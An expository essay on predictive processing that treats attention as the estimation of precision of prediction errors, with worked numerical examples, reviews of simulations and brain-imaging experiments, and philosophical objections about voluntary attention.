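# Attention and Precision-Weighting as Covert Mental Action

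## Prediction, precision and the place of action

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind according to which minds work by predicting their input and reducing the error of those predictions. The philosopher Andy Clark's *Whatever next?* (2013) sets out the general picture, describing brains as prediction machines. Researchers apply these theories to perception, learning, movement and attention. They treat attention as estimating how reliable each error signal is. Some theorists add that directing attention, imagining and thinking are themselves actions, usually called covert or mental actions. Covert action is goal-directed control of a system's own internal states, with no motor output. Overt action, such as opening a window or turning one's head, changes the world outside the system or the system's sampling of it.

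### The generative model and its errors

*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) traces the central idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. Helmholtz noticed that people see more than the signals from the eye convey. He thought the signals from the retinal nerves could differ only in hue, intensity and position, yet people see depth, and a friend who walks away does not seem to shrink. He concluded that the brain works out the causes of its sensations by unconscious inference.

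Inference of this sort needs a generative model, which is a system's internal model of how hidden causes produce its input. The causes are hidden only in that the system has no access to them except through the input. The model predicts effects from causes, for example how large an image a cup of a given size and distance casts on the retina. Perception has to infer causes from effects, which is difficult because a small cup nearby and a large cup further off can cast the same image. Adams and colleagues propose that the model also contains prior beliefs, for instance that objects keep their size as they recede, and that these rule out most of the candidate causes.

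Such models usually have several levels. In Adams and colleagues' example of reading, the meaning of a phrase predicts words, the words predict letters, and the letters predict lines and edges. At each level the system compares the actual input with what the level above predicts, and the difference is the prediction error. The system sends predictions down the levels and errors back up. If a stroke on the page slants where the predicted letter has an upright, the error may lead the system to settle on a different letter. If that letter does not belong in the predicted word, a new error arises one level higher. The exchange continues until the errors are as small as the system can make them.

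Prediction error, as Clark puts it in *Embodied Prediction*, is the sensory information that the system has yet to explain. The word "error" can mislead, since it suggests only a signal that something is wrong. Clark imagines a game in which one player describes a room from memory to another who can see it, and the second speaks only to correct the first. If the first player says that there is a vase of yellow flowers on the table, and the second objects only to the colour, the first can infer that the vase, the flowers and the table are right.

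In an early demonstration, Rao and Ballard (1999) trained a small artificial network on patches of natural scenes. Some cells in the visual cortex fire strongly at a short line and more weakly when the line extends beyond the patch of the visual field that they cover. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, point out that a plain feature detector could not behave like this, because it has no information about anything outside its patch. Rao and Ballard's network reproduced the effect. Its upper level learned to predict long lines, which are the norm in natural scenes, so a line that stopped short produced an error. This is good evidence that the scheme can reproduce a puzzling fact about the cortex, but weaker evidence that the cortex sends only errors upwards. Clark himself mentions a rival design, by Spratling, that keeps the principle but arranges the flow of predictions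 and errors differently.

A system can reduce its prediction error in two ways. It can revise the prediction to fit the input, which is perception (or learning, when the system more slowly adjusts the model itself). Or it can act to make the input fit the prediction. Someone who expects a room to be at 20 degrees and feels 26 can conclude that the room is warm, or can open the window. Clark illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper fills a basket to match a list, whereas someone recording the basket's contents writes a list to match the basket.

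### Precision and a worked update

How far the feeling of 26 degrees should move the belief it contradicts depends on how reliable the feeling is compared with the belief. In these models, the measure of reliability is precision (Π), the inverse of variance. A signal that scatters widely around the true value has high variance and therefore low precision.

Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, starts with a very simple case in which a creature with a single light receptor has to estimate the size of a piece of food from the brightness it registers. One pull draws the estimate towards the size that food usually has, and another draws it towards a size that would account for the light. The strength of each pull depends on the remaining gap and on a precision, and the estimate settles where the two pulls cancel out.

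The arithmetic is easier if the input reports the hidden quantity directly, as a feeling of warmth roughly does. Say the prior belief about the room has a mean of 20 degrees and a precision of 0.25. That is a variance of 4, or a typical deviation of 2 degrees. The observation is 26 degrees, with a precision of 1, so a typical deviation of 1 degree. If both have the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that these models assume, the resting point is:

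gain = Π(observation) / (Π(observation) + Π(prior)) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

new belief = prior mean + gain × prediction error = 20 + 0.8 × (26 − 20) = 24.8

The gain is the fraction of the prediction error that is added to the belief. Bogacz's two pulls balance at 24.8 degrees, which confirms the answer. The prior pulls down with a strength of 0.25 × 4.8 = 1.2, and the observation pulls up with a strength of 1 × 1.2 = 1.2.

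Now suppose the person has just come in from the snow and knows that cold skin is a poor judge of warmth. The skin still reports 26 degrees, but the precision they expect of that report falls to 0.25:

gain = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5

new belief = 20 + 0.5 × (26 − 20) = 23

The same datum leads to beliefs that differ by nearly two degrees because of precision-weighting, which scales the influence of a prediction error by its expected precision.

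Manjaly and Iglesias (2020) put this rule in words in *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy*. A belief changes more when the prediction error is larger and when the input is more precise relative to the prior. In the first case the ratio of input precision to prior precision is 4 to 1 and the gain is four fifths; in the second it is 1 to 1 and the gain is a half. A system can therefore arrive at 23 degrees in two ways. It can lower the observation's precision from 1 to 0.25, as above, or keep that at 1 and raise the prior's precision from 0.25 to 1. The second way produces a more certain belief, because precisions add when a system combines independent sources. The total is 2, compared with 0.5 for the first way.

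All of this depends on the precision that the system expects, which may differ from the signal's true precision. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, a paper on how animals learn from noisy information, separates true from estimated precision for this reason. In the room example, the best gain depends on the skin's true precision. Suppose the prior is sound and the skin's true precision is 1. Over many rooms, a system that uses a gain of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.8. A system that wrongly expects a precision of 0.25, and so uses a gain of 0.5, has an error of 1.25. If the skin's true precision is 0.25, the gain of 0.5 is better, with an average squared error of 2 compared with 2.72 for the gain of 0.8.

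*Consciousness in active inference* notes that the system has to infer a signal's precision, as it infers everything else. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, concludes that because precisions are the system's own estimates, the system can also control them. This conclusion matters a good deal for covert action.

### Movement as a prediction that comes true

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, describes the second route, changing the input. It holds that action, like perception, minimises free energy (a quantity that under simplifying assumptions amounts to prediction error). Action does this by changing the input until it fits the prediction. For example, a person cannot usefully revise the expectation that their blood is at about 37 degrees. Manjaly and Iglesias describe such set points as beliefs that the body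 defends. When the input departs from them, the body sweats or shivers until it returns. Precision affects this route too, because the response is stronger when the belief is more precise, as well as when the error is larger.

The theory departs furthest from the usual view in its account of voluntary movement. In the conventional account, the brain computes motor commands. An inverse model works back from a desired result to the muscle activity that would produce it, and a forward model uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like. Adams and colleagues drop both the inverse model and the commands. They propose that the motor cortex instead sends down a prediction of proprioceptive input, the signals from muscles, tendons and joints that indicate where the limbs are.

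On this account, the system raises an arm by predicting the sensations that a rising arm would produce. The prediction reaches the spinal cord, where it meets signals from an arm that is still hanging down. The mismatch excites the motor neurons, which contract the muscle. As the arm rises, its signals come to match the prediction, and the drive to the muscle decreases. The same circuit produces the knee-jerk reflex. A tap on the tendon below the knee suddenly lengthens the attached muscle, its receptors signal a length that was not predicted, and the leg kicks until the discrepancy is gone. Voluntary movement differs from this reflex in that it starts with a change in the prediction rather than in the input.

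In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) explain that a "prediction" is whatever the generative model gives as the present input, and does not have to be about the future. The word sounds odd here because the arm is not rising when the brain "predicts" the feel of its rising. Parr and colleagues compare this to the Ouija board, where sitters who expect strongly enough that the pointer will move end up moving it without meaning to.

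When the arm is hanging down but the system predicts otherwise, the error could in principle be resolved by changing the prediction or by moving the arm. *The Anatomy of Inference*, a paper that maps these models onto the structure of the brain, describes both outcomes for errors about a muscle. Adams and colleagues argue that proprioceptive predictions in the motor system are there to be fulfilled rather than corrected, because reflexes turn the error into movement at the periphery. Precision sets how forcefully this happens. In Parr and colleagues' version, the descending signal carries an expected sensation and a confidence in it, which multiplies the effect of the error on the muscle.

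Parr and colleagues cite clinical evidence for this. Damage to the tract that runs from the cortex to the spinal cord leaves patients with unusually brisk reflexes, as expected if the tract normally helps to turn the gain down. Patients who lose proprioception through inflammation of the sensory nerve cells can show slow, wandering movements of their outstretched hands once they close their eyes. The muscles apparently carry out the predictions when neither proprioception nor sight can check them. These interpretations were made after the fact, and others are possible. The equilibrium point hypothesis, an older theory, holds that the brain sets the muscle length at which a reflex begins to act. It explains stiffness after a stroke by a shift in that threshold, without relying on precision.

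Adams and colleagues also test this idea against anatomy and physiology. If motor signals are predictions, the descending connections of the motor cortex should resemble those of the visual cortex, which are diffuse and modulate activity more than they drive it. The two are alike on most of the measures reviewed, but not in the layer of cortex where the descending motor connections begin. Adams and colleagues also cite experiments in which stimulating a monkey's motor cortex for half a second brought its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had started. The muscle commands needed would differ with each starting point, so the signal seems to specify a destination. But they concede that such long stimulation is unnatural and its interpretation disputed, and the equilibrium point hypothesis would explain a signal that specifies a destination about as well. The case against detailed muscle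 commands is therefore stronger than the case for predictions in particular. Parr and colleagues themselves regard the main theories of motor control as largely compatible, with different vocabularies.

Clark observes that the theory shifts the computational difficulty of movement from calculating commands to acquiring the right prior beliefs, and he quotes Friston's admission that there is "no free lunch" in the exchange. The theory does provide a single principle for perceiving and moving, with a strict condition on moving. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* states that action can reduce free energy only by changing the sensory signals.

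Many accounts make action of this kind essential to a predictive mind. *The Problem of Meaning* ties the perception of a meaningful environment to an agent's sensorimotor autonomy, and *Active inference goes to school* contrasts the passive learning of language models with learning by engaging with the world. A system without motor outputs seems to lack such action. It might still reweight its own signals, much as the person who came in from the snow did. The question is whether that would be an action and, if so, whether it could play the role that these accounts give to the body.

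## Attention as the estimation of precision

The person who comes in from the snow discounts the signals from their skin. According to predictive processing, paying attention is the same kind of adjustment, usually in the other direction. Someone who strains to hear a faint noise in the next room raises the expected precision of the signals from their ears, so small prediction errors in those signals change their beliefs more than they would have a minute earlier. Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, worked this proposal out in simulations. They understand attention as inferring how uncertain, or how precise, signals are during perception.

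Hohwy (2012), in *Attention and Conscious Perception in the Hypothesis Testing Brain*, took up the philosophical case for treating attention as the estimation of precision while trying to explain attention and conscious perception within one general framework. Ransom and Fazelpour attribute to Hohwy, among others, the definition of attention as "the process of optimizing precision of prediction error". They explain that this definition is appealing because a theory of attention then follows from the theory of perception, without positing an extra mechanism such as a filter or a spotlight.

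Optimising precision differs from maximising it because an error's influence depends on the ratio between precisions, as in the room example. If a system doubled every precision, including that of its prior beliefs, the error's influence would not change. Attending to something therefore means raising its expected precision relative to the rest, which involves lowering the precision of noisy signals as much as raising that of clear ones. Rorot adds that the system has to track the reliability of its error signals and of its own hypotheses separately, although precision is defined the same way for both.

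Feldman and Friston's theory identifies the expected precision of a signal with the gain of the brain cells that report prediction errors about it. Neuroscientists use "gain" for how strongly a cell responds to a given input. (In the room example, gain was the fraction of an error that reaches the belief. Here it is a property of cells, and it stands for a single precision.) On this theory, attention physically consists in increasing the gain of those cells. Neuroscientists already had good evidence that attention increases the gain of sensory cells, so the theory fits many older findings. But few of those findings favour it over a theory in which attention simply amplifies whatever signal comes in, since that theory also predicts higher gain.

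### What a claim of precision costs

If a system sets its own estimates of precision, there seems to be an easy way out of error. It could set every precision close to zero, and then no error would matter. The quantity that these models minimise, free energy, rules this out. For a single signal with prediction error ε and expected precision Π, and leaving out a constant, it is:

F = ½(Πε² − ln Π)

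The first term is the squared error, weighted by precision, and the second is a penalty for low precision. Both come from the Gaussian distribution, in which the probability density of an error ε is proportional to √Π × exp(−½Πε²). F is the negative logarithm of that expression. A low precision corresponds to a wide, flat curve, which allows for large errors but gives none of them much probability. Similarly, a forecaster who says that tomorrow's temperature will be between −40 and 50 degrees will be right, but deserves almost no credit because the range is so wide.

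To find the best precision for a given error, take the slope of F with respect to Π:

dF/dΠ = ½(ε² − 1/Π)

The slope is zero at Π = 1/ε², negative below that value and positive above it, so the minimum is there. With an error of 2, the best precision is ¼.

| Expected precision Π | Weighted error Πε² | Charge −ln Π | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | −1.39 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
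| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.61 | 2.32 |

A system that starts at a precision of 1 can improve its fit by giving the signal less weight, and F falls from 2.00 to 1.19 when precision drops to 0.25. If precision drops further to 0.01, the weighted error almost disappears, but F rises to 2.32, higher than at the start. The penalty for low precision grows without limit as precision approaches zero, so a system cannot improve its fit by ignoring all error. Overestimating precision still raises F more than underestimating it by the same factor. A precision four times too high gives an F of 2.00, while one four times too low (0.0625) gives 1.51.

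Even when the precision is set to the value that minimizes F, a smaller prediction error lowers F further. At that precision, F equals ½(1 + ln ε²), which is 1.19 for an error of 2 and 0.50 for an error of 1.

One error is a poor guide to how reliable a signal is. The best single estimate of precision over a run of errors is one divided by their average square. If the errors are 1, −3, 0, 3 and −1, the squares average 4 and the best estimate is 0.25, even though one of the five predictions was exactly right. This is the ordinary estimate of an inverse variance, which is why the theory can describe attention as a kind of statistical estimation.

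The short formula does not always keep the precision estimate finite. If the system sets its belief exactly to the one observation it has, the error is zero, F reduces to −½ ln Π, and the system can keep lowering F without limit by raising its precision estimate. Full models prevent this by including the uncertainty that remains in the belief itself. They usually also include prior beliefs about how precise a given kind of signal is likely to be.

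### Cues and state-dependent precision

So far the system has adjusted a precision after seeing the errors, but people often attend in advance. A driver approaching a junction, for example, attends to the side road before any car comes out of it. To do this, the system must predict how reliable a signal will be. Feldman and Friston's main technical step was to let precision depend on the hidden states of the world, so that a hidden state determines both the signal the system should receive and how much that signal will vary.

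Fog, for example, changes what a person sees and makes sight a less reliable guide to where things are, but it barely affects hearing. Before reaching the fog, someone who hears about it on the radio can already expect their sight to be less reliable there. The report is a cue because it changes their belief about the state of the world, and the expected precisions follow from that belief.

Parr and Friston (2017), in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, carried the idea over to models in which states and observations come in a fixed number of kinds rather than as continuous quantities. There a table A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and precision is an exponent ζ (zeta) that sharpens or flattens those probabilities. *Contextual perception under active inference* writes it with a separate exponent for each state i:

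P(observation j | state i) = A(j,i)^ζ(i) / Σₖ A(k,i)^ζ(i)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an object is either dark or light, and its appearance matches its true shade 80% of the time. With ζ = 1 the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. With ζ = 2 they become 0.64/0.68 and 0.04/0.68, or about 0.94 and 0.06. With ζ = 0.5 they are about 0.67 and 0.33, and with ζ = 0 they are equal. If dark and light were equally likely beforehand, and the same ζ applies to both, a single dark-looking glimpse raises the system's belief that the object is dark from 50% to about 94% when ζ = 2, 80% when ζ = 1, and 67% when ζ = 0.5. When ζ = 0, the glimpse leaves the belief at 50%.

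A model can use these exponents to select among several sources at once. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* describes a simulated agent that uses context to determine which signals are relevant. The agent lowers the precision of the irrelevant signals and leaves that of the relevant ones unchanged. It then chooses what to look at based on salience, the information it expects to gain, which is separate from precision in these models.

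### The Posner task in simulation

Feldman and Friston tested state-dependent precision on a standard laboratory task, which the psychologist Michael Posner introduced in 1980. A participant looks at the centre of a screen. A cue such as an arrow indicates where a target is likely to appear, and the participant responds as soon as it does. The target appears where the cue pointed on valid trials and elsewhere on invalid trials. People respond faster on valid trials. In the usual version they keep their eyes still, so the difference reflects a shift of attention rather than gaze.

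In the simulation, the precision of signals from the left and right sides depends on a hidden state, and the cue changes the system's beliefs about that state. A cue to the left makes the system expect precise signals on the left. Brown and Friston (2013) describe this in *The functional anatomy of attention* as a gain setting that depends on the cue and that invalid targets then revise. After a valid cue, the target arrives on a channel whose gain is already high, so prediction errors quickly change the system's beliefs. After an invalid cue, the target arrives on a channel with low gain, so the system accumulates evidence slowly and also has to correct its expectation about precision.

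A toy calculation shows why the gain should affect reaction times. Suppose the belief that a target is present starts at 0 and moves towards a signal of strength 1, at a speed equal to the precision, Π, times the remaining error. After time t the belief is 1 − exp(−Πt). If the system responds when the belief reaches 0.8, the response takes 1.61/Π. Suppose also that signals from one side have a precision of 4 and those from the other a precision of 1, and that the cue identifies the more precise side 80% of the time. If the system averages over the two possibilities, the cued side has an expected precision of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 and the uncued side 1.6. With an uninformative cue, both sides have an expected precision of 2.5.

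The response then takes 0.47 units of time after a valid cue, 0.64 after an uninformative one and 1.01 after an invalid one. An invalid cue slows the response about twice as much as a valid cue speeds it up, because response time varies with the inverse of precision. The two expected precisions add up to 5 whatever the cue, so one side can gain only what the other loses. This makes attention look like a limited resource, but the limit comes from the model's belief that when one side is reliable the other is not, rather than from a store that could run out.

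Feldman and Friston's full model also generated simulated reaction times and electrical brain responses, which matched several known features of attention besides the advantage of valid cues. One is the trade-off between speed and accuracy. High gain on a channel lets a system respond quickly, but it also gives random noise on that channel more influence, so quick responses are more often wrong. Another is attentional capture, in which a sudden stimulus draws attention to itself. State-dependent precision can explain this, because a strong signal from an unexpected side is evidence for the state in which that side is precise.

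The model also reproduced biased competition, in which the brain's response to two stimuli shown together tends to resemble its response to whichever one the person attends to. When Feldman and Friston presented the model with an attended and an unattended stimulus simultaneously, the competition emerged from the same assumptions, without further adjustment or any mechanism built to produce it. This result is more impressive than the reaction times, because a modeller who knows that valid cues speed responses will almost inevitably build a model in which they do.

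The simulation still shows only that the theory can produce the pattern, and other models produce it too. In one family of models, the cue changes the estimated probability of a target at each location but not the estimated reliability of the signals. A network that amplifies input from the cued side will also respond faster to valid targets. Posner's task cannot separate these explanations very well, because its cue both indicates where a target is likely to be and gives the participant a reason to attend there.

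### Tests in the brain

Kok, Rahnev and colleagues used two different cues to separate attention from prediction in *Attention Reverses the Effect of Prediction in Silencing Sensory Signals*. They began with conflicting evidence about predictive coding (the version of predictive processing that Rao and Ballard's network illustrates), which implies that the visual cortex should respond less to a stimulus it predicted. Some experiments had found a smaller response, but others, notably those with attentional cues, had found a larger one.

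Kok and colleagues scanned 22 people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, to measure activity in their visual cortex. They excluded three for moving their heads and two for misunderstanding the task, and analysed data from the other 17. Each participant completed 672 trials in blocks of eight. Before each block, a word indicated how likely the stimuli were to appear on each side. "Left" or "right" meant a 75% chance of that side, and "neutral" meant an even chance. Before each trial, a small triangle showed which side to attend to, but it did not predict where the stimulus would appear. A striped patch then appeared in visual noise on one side for 50 milliseconds. Participants reported the direction of the stripes if the patch was on the attended side and otherwise did nothing.

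The participants followed the instructions closely. They responded to 95.5% of the stimuli on the attended side and 2.6% of those on the other side. They also responded faster to predicted stimuli (806 milliseconds on average) than to unpredicted ones (850 milliseconds).

In the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, the effect of prediction reversed with attention. Predicted stimuli evoked a smaller response than unpredicted ones on the unattended side (P = 0.029) but a larger one on the attended side (P = 0.039). The next two visual areas, V2 and V3, showed no significant reduction on the unattended side. On the attended side, the increase was significant in V3 (P = 0.017) and narrowly missed significance in V2 (P = 0.067).

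This reversal is the most informative of the neural results. A plain gain theory, in which attention increases every response from the attended side equally, does not predict it. Suppose a predicted stimulus produces an error of 1 and an unpredicted one an error of 2. If attention adds 3 to each response, the responses become 4 and 5, and the unpredicted stimulus still produces the larger one. If attention multiplies each response by 3, they become 3 and 6, so the effect of prediction grows but keeps its direction.

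The simplest form of the precision theory does not predict the reversal either, because it also multiplies both errors by the same number. A reversal requires precision to be higher where the system predicts a stimulus. If attention raises precision to 4 for the predicted stimulus but only to 1.5 for the unpredicted one, the weighted errors are 4 and 3. Kok and colleagues assume something like this. In their diagram, attention hardly raises precision where no stimulus is likely, and they state that they chose the exact values arbitrarily. The assumption is reasonable, and it fits Feldman and Friston's idea that precision depends on the state of the world. But the experiment supports the theory with this assumption added, and a theory with adjustable precisions could have fit the opposite result almost as easily.

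The participants may have attended more when the two cues agreed, which would explain both the quicker responses and the larger signal on the attended side. The result on the unattended side counts against this explanation. By the same reasoning, some attention should have strayed to an unattended place where a stimulus was likely and raised the signal there, but the signal fell. Kok and colleagues also found that, between the triangle and the stimulus, the effect of attention on activity was strongest when the cues disagreed.

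The results for missing stimuli are even harder to explain if attention only amplifies input. One side of the screen was empty on every trial. When participants were attending to the empty side, the corresponding part of the visual cortex responded more if a stimulus had been likely there than if it had not (P = 0.009 in V1, with similar values in V2 and V3). There was no significant difference when the empty side was unattended. Amplification can't explain the stronger response because there was no stimulus to amplify, but a system that computes prediction errors would respond to the absence of a stimulus it had predicted.

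These are small effects in 17 people, and several of the P values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05. fMRI also pools the activity of many cells. According to predictive coding, some cells carry predictions and others carry errors, and a larger response to a predicted, attended stimulus might come from the first kind. Kok and colleagues investigated the mechanism with dynamic causal modelling, which compares hypotheses about how brain areas influence themselves and each other by how well each accounts for the measurements. In the models that did best, prediction made V1's response die away faster without attention and more slowly with it. Kok and colleagues also found signs that prediction and attention together strengthened the signals from V1 to higher areas, but the model comparison was inconclusive on that point.

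Brown and Friston used the same method on a version of Posner's task, recording brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields on a scale of milliseconds. Their hypothesis concerned the superficial pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex, which, according to the theory, send prediction errors to higher areas. The comparison made it almost certain that differences in the gain of these cells contributed to the responses, and that signals from higher areas adjusted the gain. They were also more than 80% certain that, before the target appeared, the gain changed only in visual areas.

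Such figures measure how well one model does relative to the others in the comparison, and all of the models could still be wrong. The result is also consistent with a plain gain theory, in which higher areas likewise turn up the gain of sensory cells ahead of time. The theories differ on whether the cells signal the input itself or the part of it that the system failed to predict. Brown and Friston assume the second.

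Parr and Friston propose that acetylcholine, a chemical that alters how cells respond to other signals, sets sensory precision in the brain. Its receptors lie on the connections that bring sensory signals into the cortex, and they affect the gain of visual responses there. Parr and Friston describe their full mapping from equations to cell groups as speculative. *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions*, a review by Lao-Rodríguez, Cacciato-Salcedo and Malmierca (2026), reports findings from the auditory cortex that bear more directly on prediction error. Acetylcholine there strengthens the response to a sound that breaks a pattern but leaves intact the usual decline in the response to a repeated sound. If it amplified all input, it would be expected to strengthen both responses. This favours a gain that acts specifically on errors, although a drug that mimics one chemical effect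 of attention does not reproduce attention itself.

Lao-Rodríguez and colleagues also cite experiments on combining senses. When people judge an object by sight and touch together, the more reliable sense has more influence, and their judgements vary less than when they use either sense alone. This is strong evidence that the brain weights signals by their reliability, but it doesn't show that attention is this weighting. The brain might weight signals by reliability and then apply attention as a further step.

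Part of the difficulty is that nobody measures expected precision directly. Lao-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that precision accounts of mental illness become hard to falsify if researchers infer the abnormal precision from the very symptoms it should explain. Likewise, the theory doesn't explain attention if the only evidence that a signal had high expected precision is that the person attended to it. The review suggests that researchers fit a learning model to a person's choices to estimate how strongly each error changed that person's beliefs, and check the estimate against an independent measure such as pupil width. The review acknowledges that none of these methods measures precision directly, but together they limit how freely a theorist can choose precision values.

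### Block and Siegel's objection

The philosophers Ned Block and Susanna Siegel think the theory fails on some of the best-established facts about attention. Their example is contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern. Attending to a striped patch makes its contrast look higher. In one experiment they describe, people attended to a patch with a contrast of 70% until their vision adapted to it. Their sensitivity afterwards was the same as if they had adapted to an ordinary patch with a contrast of 81 to 84%. Attention seems to have affected the visual system as a real increase in contrast would have.

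Block and Siegel ask how error-weighting could produce this. Suppose a person sees the patch at 70% without attending to it. Nothing is moving, so the system predicts that it will go on seeing 70%. Then the person attends, and the apparent contrast rises to about 82%. There was no error before the rise for attention to amplify, so the theory does not explain why the apparent contrast changed. The rise then creates an error, the gap between 70% and 82%. If attention amplifies errors, they argue, the apparent contrast should now climb beyond 82%, but it does not.

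The second half of this argument is weaker. In the equations, a larger weight on an error moves the belief further towards the signal, but never past it. If the prediction is 70, the signal is 82, and the system adds 0.8 of the error to the belief at each step, the belief moves to 79.6, then about 81.5, then 81.9, and settles at 82. Amplifying the error speeds up the correction without adding anything to the signal.

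The first half is more serious, because if prediction and signal agree, the error is zero and changing its weight has no effect. A defender of the theory has to deny that they agree. Suppose the system has a prior belief that contrasts are usually low, with a mean of 20%. Without attention, it adds 0.75 of the error to that mean, so a 70% patch appears at 20 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5%. The prior keeps the belief below the signal, so some error always remains. If attention raises the fraction to 0.93, the same patch appears at 20 + 0.93 × 50 = 66.5%. An unattended 82% patch also appears at 20 + 0.75 × 62 = 66.5%. Attending to the weaker patch therefore makes it look the same as the stronger one, and the process stops there.

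This version can also account for adaptation. When the belief settles, the weighted error equals the pull of the prior, which is proportional to the distance between the belief and 20%. That distance is 46.5 points for both the attended 70% patch and the unattended 82% patch, but 37.5 for the unattended 70% patch. If cells adapt in proportion to the weighted error they carry, the attended 70% patch should have the same after-effect as the unattended 82% patch.

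This defence requires attention to raise the precision of the signal from 3 times that of the prior to about 13 times. It also implies that a patch fainter than the prior mean should look even fainter when a person attends to it. The apparent contrast of a 10% patch would drop from 12.5% to 10.7%. Block and Siegel describe the evidence as showing that attention acts like a boost in physical contrast, and they mention no such reversal. The defender can avoid the prediction by setting the prior mean to zero. Attention then multiplies the apparent contrast of every patch by the same factor, which a plain gain theory would also predict. This answers Block and Siegel's charge that the theory makes a false prediction, but not their other complaint, that it adds nothing of its own about contrast.

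Block and Siegel cite two further findings against the theory. In the first, people had to detect a square of texture at various distances from the point they were looking at. Vision is coarser away from that point, and attention sharpens it. Attention helped people find the square in the periphery. Near the centre, where vision was already fine enough, attention made them worse at the task because they saw the elements of the texture and missed the square. In the second, attending to a pattern of dots made it look larger, especially if the pattern was small. Existing explanations of these findings appeal to receptive fields, the regions of the visual field to which individual cells respond. Recordings from monkeys show that these fields shrink or shift with attention. Block and Siegel see no role for prediction error in this, because someone who fails to see the square has also failed to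 predict it, so there is no discrepancy to amplify. Defenders of the theory would have to accept that attention can act on the cells that represent the world without passing through the cells that report errors.

*The many faces of precision* (Clark, 2013), a set of replies to commentators on *Whatever next?*, offers material for an answer, though it does not address these findings specifically. Clark argues that precision-weighting can reroute signals as well as amplify them. An error with very low precision has almost no influence on the next stage, so by changing many precisions at once the brain can change which areas effectively drive which others. He holds that the mechanisms of attention are the ones that do this rerouting. Signals from higher areas can then change which feature a lower cell is tuned to, depending on the context.

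On this account, attention can change a cell's receptive field by changing the gain of its inputs. A cell in a higher visual area collects signals from many lower cells, each covering a small part of the scene. If attention raises the gain of the lower cells in the middle of its region and reduces it at the edges, the higher cell responds mainly to the middle, so its receptive field shrinks. If the gain rises on one side only, the field shifts to that side. Errors can arise even if the system doesn't predict the square, because the lower levels have their own predictions and errors about the separate elements of the texture, and attention can act on those.

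This answers the objection that the theory has to let attention bypass error cells. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the theory has no distinctive explanation, since the same reasoning works equally well if the lower cells signal plain input. The precision theory's additional assumptions are justified where the effect of attention depends on what the system predicted, as it did in Kok and colleagues' experiment, especially when an expected stimulus failed to arrive. A plain gain theory explains attention's effects on contrast, acuity and apparent size about as well, and needs fewer assumptions.

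## Voluntary attention and what precision leaves out

In Posner's task and in Kok and colleagues' experiment, a cue showed participants where to attend. Outside the laboratory, people often choose for themselves, as when someone attends to a fingernail on a whim. If attention is the estimation of precision, their choice should depend only on which signals they expect to be reliable. But people might also attend to something because they would learn a lot from it, or because it matters to them.

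### Reliability, information and importance

A watch is as reliable at the second glance as at the first. But someone who has just checked the time has little to gain from looking again, as Anil Meera, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Reclaiming Saliency*, point out. What a person can expect to learn from a signal is their uncertainty before sampling it, minus their average uncertainty afterwards. For a yes-or-no question to which the answer is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

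H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the earlier example, the object's appearance matches its true shade 80% of the time. If dark and light are equally likely beforehand, a glimpse reduces the person's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72, an expected gain of 0.28 bits. If the person is already 95% sure that the object is dark, a glimpse reduces the uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 0.23 on average, a gain of about 0.06. The glimpse is equally reliable in both cases, but the person can expect to learn only a fifth as much in the second.

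People can also learn a lot about things that do not matter to them. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* cites a study by Alfred Yarbus, who recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a painting of a family. They looked more at the clothes and furniture when he asked them to judge the family's material circumstances, and most at the faces when he asked them to guess ages. The faces held the same information throughout, but the viewers needed it only to guess ages.

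A signal can also be important without being reliable. *The Many Faces of Attention* (Ransom and Fazelpour, 2020) describes a hiker in the Pacific Northwest who hears a rustle in a bush. The rustle is most likely the wind or a bird, so it is poor evidence of a cougar. The hiker should still attend to it, because ignoring a real cougar could be fatal.

### Choosing between two films

Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, argue that expected precision cannot explain voluntary attention. Their example is an experiment by Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen (1975), who used half-silvered mirrors to show people two films in the same part of the visual field. One was a close view of a hand-clapping game, and the other a more distant view of a ball game. The films overlapped the way the view outside and the reflection of a lit room overlap in a window at dusk. Participants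 could easily follow either game while ignoring the other, and they could switch at will, but they were bad at following both at once.

Predictive processing explains some of this well. A system that expects a hand game does not have to separate the films first, because its hypothesis already picks out the parts of the mixture that belong to that game. Following both games is hard because the system assigns a very low probability to two games happening in the same place. But the size of the prediction errors cannot determine which film the viewer attends to. Someone following the hand game has not predicted the ball game, so the ball game produces larger errors, yet they ignore it. Attention cannot simply go to the smallest errors either, because a sudden bang produces large errors and still attracts attention. The theory therefore relies on precision to explain what attention selects.

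The argument against this has four premises:

1. Attention consists in adjusting the weights of prediction errors, and what adjusts them is an expectation of precision. This is Hohwy's view.
2. The system forms these expectations by learning how precise its signals are in different conditions, such as daylight and fog.
3. The two films are equally clear, and nothing in the viewer's experience suggests that either will be the more precise.
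4. The viewer can still attend to either film, and can switch without any outside cue.

It follows that what the viewer has learned about the reliability of the signals does not settle which film they attend to.

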